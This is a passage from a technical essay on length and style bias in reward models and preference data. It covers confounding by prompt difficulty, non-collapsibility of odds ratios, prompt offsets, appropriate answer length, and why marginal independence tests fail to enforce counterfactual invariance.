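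Adding a term for each model's overall strength, as many arena analyses do, doesn't help here. The two models tie on easy prompts, so the regression would estimate equal strength and still attribute the entire advantage on hard prompts to length. The strength term would have to vary with difficulty. Even then, the data in the table would be insufficient because of a lack of overlap: hard prompts always have the same length gap.

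*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of language models that grade medical answers, uses this sort of adjustment. It compares answers to the same question graded by the same judge, and controls for the model that wrote each answer and the answer's position. On one set of questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better and a rubric score 0.59 higher. For six-turn conversations from a second set, it was associated with a rank 3 places better. The adjustment rules out the explanations that longer answers did better because the questions were easier or because the models that wrote them were better overall. The same pattern could still appear if a model wrote more on the questions it knew more about.

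Other evidence can change how a correlation between length and score is interpreted. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six configurations of two language models answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six then graded all the answers, usually with an official answer or marking criteria. Within a question, the median rank correlation between length and score was between +0.60 and +0.74 for every judge. Yet Claude Sonnet 5's answers, at about 520 characters, averaged 0.875 of full marks, barely more than the 0.868 for GPT-5.6 Luna's, at about 230. The best and worst sets of answers both came from Luna and were nearly the same length. Lin concludes that the judges rewarded completeness, since an answer that covers more of the marking criteria is usually longer.

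That is a reasonable reading, though the comparison between two models can't establish it. If Sonnet's answers were slightly worse in content, a small bonus for length could have made the averages equal. The judges also had marking guidance that ordinary raters lack. The study does show that a strong correlation within questions is compatible with little or no reward for length itself.

Experiments can go further by changing the length gap. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare pieces of legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers chose the piece with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, but that piece was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so the original labels can't show whether the lawyers were responding to quality or length.

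The researchers then reversed the length gap. They kept each excellent piece and generated a new version of the weaker one, aiming to make it longer than the excellent piece by as much as the old version had been shorter. If the excellent piece had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new version would have about 1,300. Twelve of the original lawyers made 300 of these comparisons, each on a pair they had judged before. The excellent pieces' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

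Yang and colleagues divide the original advantage between quality and length by assuming that the reversal changes only the sign of length's contribution. If Q is the contribution of quality and L that of length, the win rate is 0.5 + Q + L before the reversal and 0.5 + Q − L after it. Solving these equations gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about two thirds of the advantage. This division is very uncertain, since the 95% interval for quality's share runs from 6% to 57%. The assumption is also doubtful, because the longer rivals may contain more useful analysis, in which case part of L could be an improvement in content. In this study, both gaps were caused by the instruction to write at a given level rather than by the difficulty of the task, but the statistical problem is the same.

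In the original comparisons, the better piece won 64.0% of the time when the length gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest, with no clear trend in between. This counts against the idea that each extra word earned a fixed bonus. The lawyers may have responded more to which piece was longer than to how much longer it was.

### Why pooled logistic coefficients differ

A single length coefficient can mislead even if length has the same effect on every prompt and the length gap is unrelated to quality. This is because logistic regression and the Bradley–Terry model use odds ratios and their logarithms, which are non-collapsible. Their value for a whole population is not necessarily a weighted average of their values in the subgroups.

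*Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) gives a numerical example about a medical treatment that also applies to comparing two answers. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of prompt, and a coin toss decides whether answer A is the same length as answer B or 100 words longer. The extra 100 words add 1 to A's log-odds of winning on either kind of prompt. The two kinds differ only in the quality gap between the answers, which gives A log-odds of −1.5 on one kind and +0.5 on the other when the lengths are equal.

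| Prompts | A wins, equal length | A wins, 100 words longer | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has weaker content | 18.2% | 37.8% | 1 |
| A has stronger content | 62.2% | 81.8% | 1 |
| All | 40.2% | 59.8% | 0.79 |

The coin toss rules out confounding, and the effect is identical on both kinds of prompt, but the pooled coefficient is 21% too small. The S-shaped curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is steepest around 50% and flatter towards the ends, so averaging the probabilities and converting the average back to log-odds doesn't give the average of the original log-odds. The difference in win rates, by contrast, is about 20 percentage points in every row, because differences in probability are collapsible.

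The pooled value can fall outside the range of the subgroup values. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical drug trial with an odds ratio of 0.167 for women and 0.166 for men. The odds ratio for everyone together is 0.26, which is closer to 1, the value for no effect, so the drug would look weaker in the whole population than in either group.

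This matters when adding information about the prompt to a regression changes the length coefficient. According to *Rothman diagrams* (2023), a work on the geometry of causal inference in epidemiology, such a change can come from any mixture of confounding, effect modification and non-collapsibility. Non-collapsibility can pull the pooled coefficient towards zero but not past it. An increase from 0.8 to 1 after the adjustment may therefore occur without any confounding, but non-collapsibility alone cannot explain a change from negative to positive.

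The distortion is often small. In the example, the two kinds of prompt differ greatly in how often A wins at equal length (18% and 62%). If those win rates were 27% and 50%, the pooled coefficient would be 0.94. Confounding by the quality gap has no such limit, and in the example of easy and hard prompts it produced an apparent effect of length where there was none.

### Comparing rewards across prompts

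The offset that preference labels leave undetermined matters when a developer compares rewards for answers to different prompts. Developers usually do this to filter training data, scoring a large collection of answers with a reward model and keeping the highest-scoring ones.

Suppose a developer keeps the two highest-scoring of the four answers from the first illustration. The lookup answers score 8 and 9 and the analysis answers score 5 and 6, so the developer keeps both lookup answers, which average 100 words. A reward model that added 5 points to every analysis answer would fit preference labels equally well, but the developer would then keep both analysis answers, which average 350 words. The offset alone can therefore make the filtered training data shorter or longer, regardless of what the reward model has learned about length within a prompt.

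In practice, offsets are not arbitrary. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, tested whether one can predict the average reward for a model's answers to a prompt before the model has answered. They sampled 32 answers to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five language models, and used a linear model to predict the average reward from a numerical summary of each prompt. For one reward model, the predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variance across all prompts, and 19% to 50% within categories such as coding or maths. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't guarantee this predictability. Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that reward models settle on a common scale because their training data have many prompts with few answers each. The scale could still be wrong, since a reward model could consistently favour certain topics.

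Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether the offsets are useful. They took 378 HelpSteer prompts with four rated answers each and kept the 30% of answers that a reward model scored highest. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average reward for other, separately generated answers to the same prompt. This subtraction doesn't change the ranking within any prompt, but it made the selected answers 0.07 to 0.33 points less helpful on a scale from 0 to 4 with all six reward models in their main analysis. The original scores had favoured prompts whose answers were better overall, and subtracting the averages removed that information.

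Removing every difference between prompts is therefore a poor default for filtering, though the offsets contain a good deal that human ratings don't support. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores but almost none of the variance in human ratings.

One way to pin down the offset is to train on single ratings. If h(x, y) is the human rating, the loss for one answer is

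(r(x, y) + c(x) − h(x, y))²,

which does change with c(x), so training pulls the average reward for each prompt towards its average rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with and without this pull. With 1.7 billion parameters, the version that learned the averages selected answers rated 0.118 points higher than the version that didn't, although it ranked slightly fewer pairs correctly within prompts (75.3% against 76.1%). A preliminary test found no difference between models fine-tuned on data selected with and without the subtraction, so a benefit to the final model remains unproven.

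Raters can also compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require both answers to share a prompt. It shows that if rewards follow a bell curve for each prompt, answers to different prompts are on average further apart in reward, so raters can more easily order them correctly. But the prompt offsets no longer cancel, which leaves the difference c(x₁) − c(x₂) in the comparison. A short lookup answer could then beat a long analysis just because its question was easier, which is the same confounding found in pooled ratings.

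Reinforcement learning often needs no common scale. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several answers to one prompt and standardises their rewards:

standardised reward = (reward − average for the prompt) / (standard deviation for the prompt).

An offset raises the reward and the average equally, so subtracting the average removes it. In the first illustration, the shorter answer gets −1 and the longer one +1 on both prompts.

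Standardising doesn't remove a preference for longer answers to the same prompt, and it can magnify it. If two answers were equally good and the reward model gave the longer one a bonus of only 0.1, their standardised rewards would again be −1 and +1. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit for demographic bias. If a reward model scores a warm tone higher when the prompt mentions one group and a plain list higher when it mentions another, GRPO will still train the policy to answer the two prompts in different styles.

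## Appropriate length depends on the prompt

An extra hundred words can have different effects on different prompts because the appropriate length differs. A prompt's appropriate length is the one that serves it best when the quality of the content is held fixed. Extra words help an answer that is shorter than this and harm one that is longer.

### Average, rewarded and minimum lengths

Appropriate length is easy to confuse with lengths that are simpler to measure, such as the average length of models' answers. Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) report in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* that GPT-4 Turbo averaged 324 words on the AlpacaEval prompts, while Claude 3 Opus averaged 219. Both models answered the same prompts, so at most one of these averages can match the length the prompts needed.

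The length people say they value may not serve them best either. In a small user study in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), an AI assistant asked clarifying questions within fairly long answers. Only one of ten participants directly answered those questions, partly because people didn't always notice them. Participants often scanned the answers instead of reading them through, yet they tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive ones. If raters judge the same way, preference labels will favor answers with some text that people don't read.

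The shortest correct answer can be too short. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested five language models on 100 everyday decisions. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. One model, given a stored note that the user wanted very short answers without warnings, replied, "Under an eave or awning." The reply is true but leaves out the danger of carbon monoxide. With a milder note that the user preferred short, simple answers, the same model kept the warning about distance in 23 words. The first reply has less content than the second, so comparing them doesn't show which length is better for the same content. The baselines in YapBench come closer to appropriate length, but they are still minimums.

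Some prompts, such as the earlier question about preparing for a marathon, don't determine a single appropriate length. Yuan and colleagues point out that context often narrows the range, such as when the user is on a phone or listening to a spoken answer. Without such context, the appropriate length is at best a range, or an average over the people who might send that prompt.

### A worked example

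Kobalczyk and van der Schaar put this idea into a simple formula. Let z be the conciseness of an answer. Their reward is

β₀(z − γ₀)² for summarisation and β₁(z − γ₁)² for creative writing,

where γ₀ and γ₁ are the best levels of conciseness for the two tasks. They expect γ₀ to be higher than γ₁, because a summary should be more concise than a story. They don't give the signs of β₀ and β₁, but both must be negative. If they were positive, γ₀ and γ₁ would be the worst levels, and the reward would grow without limit as an answer moved away from them. With negative values, making an answer more concise, from γ₁ to γ₀, improves a summary and spoils a story.

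A version with length in place of conciseness can be worked out in numbers. Let L be an answer's length and L* the appropriate length for the prompt, and suppose that

utility = −¼ · (log₂(L / L*))².

An answer of the appropriate length has a utility of 0. One that is twice or half as long loses 0.25, and one eight times as long loses 2.25. The factor of ¼ is arbitrary, but the formula uses ratios because 50 extra words matter more in a 50-word answer than in a 1,000-word one.

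The utilities of two answers with equal content, one of 100 words and one of 400, can serve as rewards in the Bradley–Terry model.

| Appropriate length | Utility of 100 words | Utility of 400 words | Prefer 100 words | Prefer 400 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | −0.25 | −2.25 | 88% | 12% |
| 400 words | −1 | 0 | 27% | 73% |

Raters strongly prefer the short answer on one kind of prompt and clearly prefer the long one on the other. If the two kinds are equally common, the longer answer wins about 43% of all comparisons, and a developer who saw only this figure would wrongly conclude that raters slightly prefer brevity.

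Expanding the square shows how the prompt enters the comparison:

utility = −¼(log₂ L)² + ½(log₂ L*)(log₂ L) − ¼(log₂ L*)².

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is a prompt offset and cancels. The middle term is the answer's length times a quantity that depends on the prompt, so it doesn't cancel. For these two answers, the log-odds of preferring the longer one simplify to log₂(L*/200), which is zero when the appropriate length L* is 200 words and rises by 1 each time L* doubles.

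If a developer kept this curve but assumed a single appropriate length for all prompts, the pooled win rate of 43% would give an estimate of about 162 words. That is more than three times the appropriate length for the first kind of prompt and less than half the appropriate length for the second.

A difference in content quality can also hide the appropriate length. Even where 50 words is appropriate and the 400-word answer loses 2 logits for its length, it would win 73% of comparisons if its content were 3 logits better. The appropriate length for lookups could therefore be short even though the length coefficient for lookups in Search Arena is positive.

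### Explicit requests for length

The appropriate length is a matter of judgement on most prompts. Prompts that state a length allow a cleaner test, because a researcher can keep both answers and change only the prompt. If answers of 100 and 400 words are equally good, the shorter one should win when the user asks for at most 150 words, and the longer one when the user asks for at least 300. A score based only on the answers can't produce both results, because it would have to rank each answer above the other. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a method for removing length bias, but accepts that such requests can create a genuine correlation between length and preference.

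*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) applies this design to many kinds of request. Its data sets contain more than 20,000 synthetic examples in which a context accompanies the prompt. Each context that favours one of two answers is paired with a context that favours the other answer, so a reward model that ignored the context would be right half the time.

Yuan and colleagues used reversals of this kind for training. They started with 3,200 prompts from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, each with a better and a worse answer according to human rankings. They dropped pairs of answers whose lengths differed by less than 10 words, then made two new examples from each remaining pair by adding a maximum length to the prompt. Suppose a 300-word answer had beaten a 200-word one. The first example would set a limit of 310 words, which both answers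 meet, and keep the label. The second would set a limit between 200 and 300 words, which the 300-word answer breaks, and reverse the label. If the shorter answer had won, both examples would keep the label.

The paper reports 1,083 reversed labels, but this seems to be a mistake. The procedure reverses one label for each pair in which the longer answer had won, and the paper reports 1,894 such pairs.

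The test used 802 AlpacaEval prompts, each with an added word limit equal to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models of the time. The model's answer to each prompt was compared with that shortest answer and lost automatically if it was over the limit. The table shows the results for Llama 2 70B, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Training data or method | Answers over the limit | Win rate | Win rate of answers within the limit |
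|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 65.8% | 4.6% | 13.5% |
| Original labels and a general length penalty | 45.0% | 7.7% | 14.0% |
| Original labels and length-instructed labels | 7.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |

Training on length instructions tripled the win rate, almost entirely because more answers met the length limit. Among answers that met the limit, the win rate hardly changed, although the prompts for these answers differ between rows.

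The general penalty made answers shorter without matching them to the request. When the researchers cut every limit to a tenth of its original value, the models trained with and without this penalty broke nearly all of the limits, while the model trained on length instructions broke fewer than 10%. That model had learned to follow limits rather than to be brief in general, since it averaged 220 words on prompts with no limit, compared with 211 after standard training. This distinction was less clear for the smaller Llama 3 8B, whose answers to prompts with no limit fell from 188 to 158 words.

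These results are from 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo exceeded 49% of the length limits, so they are weak evidence of how well current models follow such instructions. The method also covered only maximum lengths, stated in one fixed wording. The results still show that a uniform length penalty is a poor substitute for information about the requested length.

### Comparing two prompts for one answer

Reversing a label because the original winner breaks a length limit rewards an answer that people had judged to be worse. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to teach length instructions without this conflict.

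They first checked how much ordinary reward models use the prompt. They trained six on OpenAssistant labels and replaced each test prompt with an unrelated one. The models still chose the same answer in over 85% of cases, and their accuracy stayed at around 60%. Always choosing the longer answer would have been about as accurate, because 60% of the preferred answers were longer. The models also scored close to 50% on a test in which two answers had the same meaning but only one obeyed a length instruction.

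Training directly on length-instructed pairs raised accuracy on this test to at least 85%, but brought little or no improvement on a second test, which measured whether the models recognised better content. For the second test, the language model GPT-4o rewrote each pair twice, so that the better answer was shorter in one version and longer in the other. One model, Llama-3.1-8B-Base, fell from 59% to 51% on the content test after training on reversed labels.

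Cai and colleagues instead hold the answer fixed and compare two prompts. Their response-conditioned Bradley–Terry model concerns one answer y and prompts x and x′:

P(x preferred to x′, given y) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x′, y)).

To see what this changes, split the reward into a prompt offset c(x), a part f(y) that depends only on the answer, and a part g(x, y) for how well the answer fits the prompt. In an ordinary comparison, c(x) cancels. In the response-conditioned comparison, f(y) cancels, including any fixed bonus for length. The difference that remains is

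c(x) − c(x′) + g(x, y) − g(x′, y).

The prompt offsets no longer cancel, so a reward model could fit the data using the prompt alone. If every training pair added a length instruction that the answer broke, the model could simply give low scores to all prompts with length instructions. Cai and colleagues therefore use two kinds of pair. For the originally preferred answer, they add an instruction that it breaks, so the answer should score higher with the plain prompt. For the rejected answer, they add an instruction that it obeys, so the answer should score higher with the instruction. When they trained with only one kind of pair, accuracy on length instructions was between 33% and 46%, and the gain on the content test disappeared.

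It isn't obvious that an answer deserves a higher score when it meets a length limit than when the user sets no limit. This assumption is easier to defend as a training device than as a description of what people want. But the method did improve the reward models' judgement of content, raising their accuracy on the content test from 54–61% to 70–73%. Cai and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct directly on the combined data. With GPT-4o as the judge, the trained model beat its starting version in 64% of comparisons, compared with 43% after ordinary preference training, while its answers were 17% shorter.

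They also rewrote answers at three different lengths and found that the new reward model's scores changed least, which they count as a success. But when the prompt doesn't state a length, the scores should stay the same only if all three lengths would serve the user equally well. Their training examples teach a reward model to recognise a length the user states, but include none where the prompt only implies one. Some other methods adapt the length correction to the prompt.

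### Matching prompts to different styles

The benchmark *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, May 2026) tests less direct requests. Language models wrote four answers to each of 1,097 prompts in deliberately different styles. The styles varied in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, each with five levels, such as terse to verbose for conciseness.

A language model then read the four answers and wrote a new prompt for each one, so that only that answer would be the right choice. For the terse, formal answer to a question about armed robbery, it wrote a prompt requesting a precise legal definition. For the casual, verbose answer, it wrote one about explaining the term to teenagers at a community safety workshop. Both prompts make one length more suitable than another without specifying a word count.

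This design gives an exact baseline for a reward model that ignores the prompt. Such a model would rank the four answers the same way for every prompt, so its top-ranked answer would be correct for one prompt in four. For any two answers, it would be right on the prompt written for one and wrong on the prompt written for the other, so its pairwise accuracy would be 50%.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The highest accuracy was 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on picking the right answer from all four. A model that ignored the prompt would score 50% and 25%, so the leading models do use the prompt, but they close only 40% of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy on pairs, and about a third on the choice among four.

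The models are also sensitive to wording. Each prompt had two paraphrases that expressed the same preference. The reward model with the best pairwise accuracy ranked the four answers identically under all three wordings only 58% of the time. A large language model that wrote out its ranking had almost as high a pairwise accuracy, at 69.77%, but ranked the answers identically under all three wordings only 16% of the time.

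RMGAP doesn't isolate length, because its answers differ in several aspects of style at once. Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and the researchers manually checked a random 20% of the data. Real users' prompts may also be less clear about what they want than prompts written to fit a particular answer. But the results suggest that a reward model won't necessarily learn the appropriate style just because it receives the prompt as input.

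### Appropriate structure

Appropriate structure can be defined in the same way, as the arrangement of paragraphs, lists, headings and emphasis that best serves a prompt when the content is held fixed. Numbered steps help someone assembling a shelf, who has to follow them in order and find their place again after each one, but they would spoil a letter of condolence.

Explicit requests can reverse labels here too. If one answer is a bulleted list and the other has the same content in prose, the better answer changes when the user replaces "as a list" with "in one paragraph". One prompt in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* is a request for a five-paragraph essay, in a fixed format, about why pineapple belongs on pizza. A bulleted answer would fail to meet that request even if its arguments were good.

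Unlike length, structure has no single scale. A table makes items easy to compare, while a numbered list shows their order. A code block preserves the indentation that a Python program needs to run, but has no such use in a poem. This difference may explain why code blocks had opposite results on coding and writing prompts in the French arena. A correction based on the total amount of formatting would treat these features as interchangeable.

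The best structure also depends on length. Three headings may help a reader navigate an 800-word guide but would be excessive in a 50-word reply. RMGAP had a separate setting for each aspect of style, but the length of the answers still varied with the structure setting as well as the conciseness setting. An estimate of the effect of headings in long answers may therefore not apply to short ones.

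### Is length only a proxy for content?

Someone might object that users don't want words for their own sake. A 16-week marathon plan is longer than an answer that gives a date because it contains more information. On this view, the appropriate length is whatever the appropriate content requires, so a reward model that scored content correctly could ignore length.

Shortening answers often makes them worse, because of the content they lose rather than the length itself. Cahyono found that storing the single line "prefers short, simple answers" shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers and raised the share that missed a critical point from 16% to 64%. GPT-6 Luna's answers also got shorter, and the share rose from 4% to 12%.

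Cahyono also tested two remedies on users whose stored profile described them as anxious and fond of brevity, and who asked the model to keep things simple. The first was an instruction never to omit critical information and to say if details were missing. It mostly led the models to disclose gaps rather than fill them, and 58% of Gemini's answers still missed a critical point, down from 68%. The second had the model list the points the user must know before considering the profile, and this restored more of the content in four of the five models.

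Once length is separated from content, the meaning of appropriate length depends on what counts as content. If every difference in wording is a difference in content, length can't vary while content stays fixed, and appropriate length has no meaning. If only the final result counts, a bare number and a full proof have the same content, so this definition is too crude for most purposes. A practical compromise is to treat an answer's claims, steps, warnings and examples as its content. Two answers can then have the same content even if one repeats itself, explains more slowly or spells out how its points are connected.

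Length still matters at this level because extra words take time to read and may not fit the space where the user needs the text. A slower explanation may help a beginner but bore an expert. Separating wording from content works least well for creative writing, one of the two tasks in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, because a story's wording is a large part of its content.

There is weak evidence that longer replies can be worse for reasons other than their content. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) studies students' responses to an AI tutor. After adjustment for concrete elaboration and emotional language, each extra 100 words in a reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn, and about 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. But the study was observational,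 and more confused students may have received longer explanations, in which case the student's message would be a confounder.

A reward model can take appropriate length into account without letting it override correctness. For school maths problems, Fein and colleagues want correct answers to get the same reward whatever their length, so that verbosity alone never makes an incorrect answer score higher. They say they are not trying to make reward models neutral about length in general. But if a user asks for only the final number, a correct page of working should score lower than the number alone. Requiring only that correct answers score higher than incorrect ones would allow for this preference.

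Whether a reward model meets this weaker requirement depends on how heavily it weights length relative to correctness. Suppose the appropriate length is 50 words, the correct answer has 400 and the incorrect one has 100. In the worked example, the correct answer's length puts it 2 logits behind the incorrect one. The correct answer still wins 73% of the time if correctness is worth 3 logits, but the incorrect answer wins 73% of the time if correctness is worth only 1, even though the reward model uses the right length for the prompt.

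## Can a reward model ignore style on every prompt?

A reward model that accounted for appropriate length would have to estimate that length for each prompt. Several research groups have the simpler aim of building a reward model that ignores length and formatting on every prompt. This aim can mean three different things, and some methods are meant to achieve one but enforce another.

### Three conditions

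*Counterfactual invariance* concerns what would happen to a single answer. A reward model is counterfactually invariant to length if an answer's score would stay the same when only its length changed. If y(l) is the version of answer y with length l, the condition is

r(x, y(l)) = r(x, y(l′)) for every prompt x, every answer y, and all lengths l and l′.

*Marginal independence* holds if scores pooled over all prompts have the same distribution at every answer length, so that knowing an answer's length doesn't help us predict its score.

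*Independence given the prompt* applies the same requirement to each prompt separately. Among the answers to any one prompt, scores must have the same distribution at every length.

Marginal independence is the easiest to check, because a developer needs only a list of scores and lengths. Checking independence given the prompt requires many answers to each prompt, but preference data usually have only two. Checking counterfactual invariance requires rewritten answers that differ from the originals only in length, and these are hard to produce.

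### From stress tests to reward models

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, introduced counterfactual invariance as a formal version of a stress test, where a developer changes part of a text that shouldn't matter, such as the gender of a sentence's subject, and checks whether a classifier's prediction changes. Altered texts are not always available, so the researchers worked out what pattern an invariant classifier's predictions would show on ordinary data.

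The pattern depends on the causal graph. If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, then in the simplest case an invariant classifier's predictions are independent of the attribute. If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's opinion shapes the review, the predictions are independent of the attribute among texts with the same label. Veitch and colleagues turned each pattern into a training penalty. Their results assume that the attribute and the rest of the text have no common cause. They accept that a common cause would make the procedure remove more than it should.

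In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to reward models. They write T for the prompt and answer together and Z for the attribute to ignore, such as length. They define invariance as r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) and infer that an invariant reward must be marginally independent of Z. They regard this as only a necessary condition, so a reward model could satisfy it without being invariant.

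To enforce it, they sort all answers into bins by length and compare the distributions of rewards in each pair of bins. Their measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a similarity function, called a kernel, which can be chosen to equal 1 for identical rewards and to fall towards 0 as rewards move apart. For two bins,

MMD² = (average similarity within the first bin) + (average similarity within the second bin) − 2 × (average similarity between the bins).

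This is zero if the two bins have the same distribution of rewards. The full training objective adds the discrepancies to the usual loss:

average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) + λ × (sum of MMD over all pairs of bins),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Wang and colleagues also test a "conditional" version, which computes the penalty separately for chosen and rejected answers. It conditions on the label, as in one of the patterns that Veitch and colleagues derived, rather than on the prompt. A bin of chosen answers therefore still mixes answers to every kind of prompt.

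For their length experiment, they trained Llama-3 8B on preference data from AlpacaFarm. They tried 10, 20 and 30 bins, five values of λ from 0.1 to 100, and four strengths of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which gave 60 policies. They compared these with 56 policies trained on an ordinary reward model, most of them with an explicit length penalty. Both versions of the causal reward model gave a better trade-off between win rate and length.

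They then had the reward models rank 50 answers to each prompt. Reward models trained with a larger λ tended to rank shorter answers higher. Because the ranked answers all respond to the same prompt, this is good evidence that the penalty weakened the average preference for length within prompts. But Wang and colleagues don't break the result down by kind of prompt, so it is unclear whether the penalty also lowered the rank of long answers to prompts that needed them.

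### How a pooled test can go wrong

Counterfactual invariance does not imply marginal independence when the prompt affects both length and the reward. The examples below use invented rewards, and their results follow from the definitions rather than from experiments.

For example, a lookup prompt might have answers of 50 and 150 words, and an analysis prompt might have answers of 300 and 400. One reward model favors longer answers, and another gives a score that depends only on the prompt.

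| Prompt | Length | Length-biased model | Prompt-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 50 words | 1 | 1 |
| Lookup | 150 words | 2 | 1 |
| Analysis | 300 words | 1 | 2 |
| Analysis | 400 words | 2 | 2 |

Suppose a developer uses two bins, for answers under and over 200 words. The length-biased model gives one reward of 1 and one of 2 in each bin, so the MMD is zero and the model passes. Yet the longer answer to each prompt gets a reward one point higher, which gives it a 73% chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry model.

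The prompt-only model gives every response in the lower bin a reward of 1 and every response in the upper bin a reward of 2. With the common kernel exp(−(a − b)²/2), the similarity between rewards of 1 and 2 is 0.607, so the squared MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.607, or about 0.79. The model fails even though length has no effect on its scores. Its scores for the two prompts differ only by a prompt offset, which cancels whenever two responses to the same prompt are compared.

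Splitting answers into chosen and rejected doesn't solve the problem. If raters chose the longer answer on both prompts, the length-biased model gives both chosen answers a reward of 2 and both rejected answers a reward of 1. Rewards don't vary with length in either group, so the model passes the conditional test no matter how narrow the bins are. The prompt-only model fails again, because it gives the 150-word chosen answer a reward of 1 and the 400-word chosen answer a reward of 2.

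Conditioning on the label does help when the label links the attribute to quality. To study flattery, Wang and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer with 80% probability and to the rejected answer with 20% probability, so chance alone decided which chosen answers had it. After training with an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase on 93% of test prompts. The figure fell to 63% with the unconditional penalty and 20% with the conditional one. But length in ordinary preference data is not assigned randomly like this.

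Narrower bins would catch the length-biased model in the unconditional test, because rewards of 1, 2, 1 and 2 at four separate lengths are plainly different. But they can't catch every such model. Suppose that each prompt has a typical answer length μ, which follows a normal distribution across prompts with a mean of 500 words and a standard deviation of 100. Answers to the same prompt are normally distributed around μ with a standard deviation of 50. Let the reward for an answer of length L be

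r = (L − μ)/100 − 0.25 × (μ − 500)/100.

On every prompt, an extra 100 words raises the reward by 1. But the prompt offset is lower on prompts with longer typical answers. The covariance between reward and length is the sum of a part from differences within prompts and a part from differences between them:

50²/100 − 0.25 × 100²/100 = 25 − 25 = 0.

Reward and length are both sums of the same normally distributed quantities, so zero covariance makes them independent. A pooled test would therefore miss the length bias no matter how many bins or how much data it used.

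Exact cancellation requires a particular offset, but there is some reason to expect training to move the model towards it. Suppose a reward model starts with a bonus of 1 point per 100 words and gives the four answers in the table 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 4. Subtracting 2.5 from the scores of both analysis answers would bring the two-bin penalty to zero without changing the preference loss, because the offset cancels in that loss. Removing the length bonus would also bring the penalty to zero, but it would raise the preference loss if raters favoured longer answers. In that case, the full objective is lower for the model that keeps its bias and shifts the offset. Real training may not reach this solution, and the ranking experiment suggests that it didn't fully reach it.

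### Why the step fails

Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show that an invariant score is independent of the attribute conditional on a valid adjustment set, which is a set of variables that blocks every path between the two except the attribute's own effect. If the attribute and score have no common cause, this set can be empty, so the two are marginally independent. If the prompt affects both length and score, the set must include the prompt.

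The error is easy to make because "not affected by length" sounds like "independent of length". Wang and colleagues correctly say that an invariant reward can depend only on the part of T that length doesn't affect. This part includes the prompt, since lengthening an answer doesn't change the question. But the prompt is correlated with length, so a reward that uses the prompt can be invariant to length and still be correlated with it.

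Even for a given prompt, scores are independent of length only if nothing else links the two. If longer answers to a prompt also have better content, as in the earlier example of a stronger and a weaker model, forcing scores to be independent of length within each prompt would penalise good content. Avoiding this would require adjusting for content quality as well as the prompt.

Independence does not imply invariance either. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often a score would change if the attribute changed. For example, suppose that half of the short answers to a prompt and half of the long ones use lists. A reward model gives 2 to long answers in prose and short answers with lists, and 1 to all others. Half of the scores are 1 and half are 2 at either length, so the scores are independent of length. Yet switching any answer between short and long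 without changing its format would change its score.

Researchers who study fair algorithms have had a similar dispute. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) defines a decision about someone as fair if it would have been the same had an attribute such as race been different. Demographic parity, which corresponds to marginal independence, requires only that decisions have the same distribution in every group. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects a claim that the two are equivalent and constructs predictors that satisfy parity but violate counterfactual fairness.

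*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) shows that counterfactual fairness does imply parity in its model without confounding, and notes that parity is vulnerable to Simpson's paradox, the kind of reversal seen in the tutoring table. Women had a lower overall admission rate at Berkeley largely because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. The department has the same role in the arithmetic as the prompt, but its causal role is different because an applicant's sex may affect the choice of department, whereas the length of an answer can't affect the prompt.

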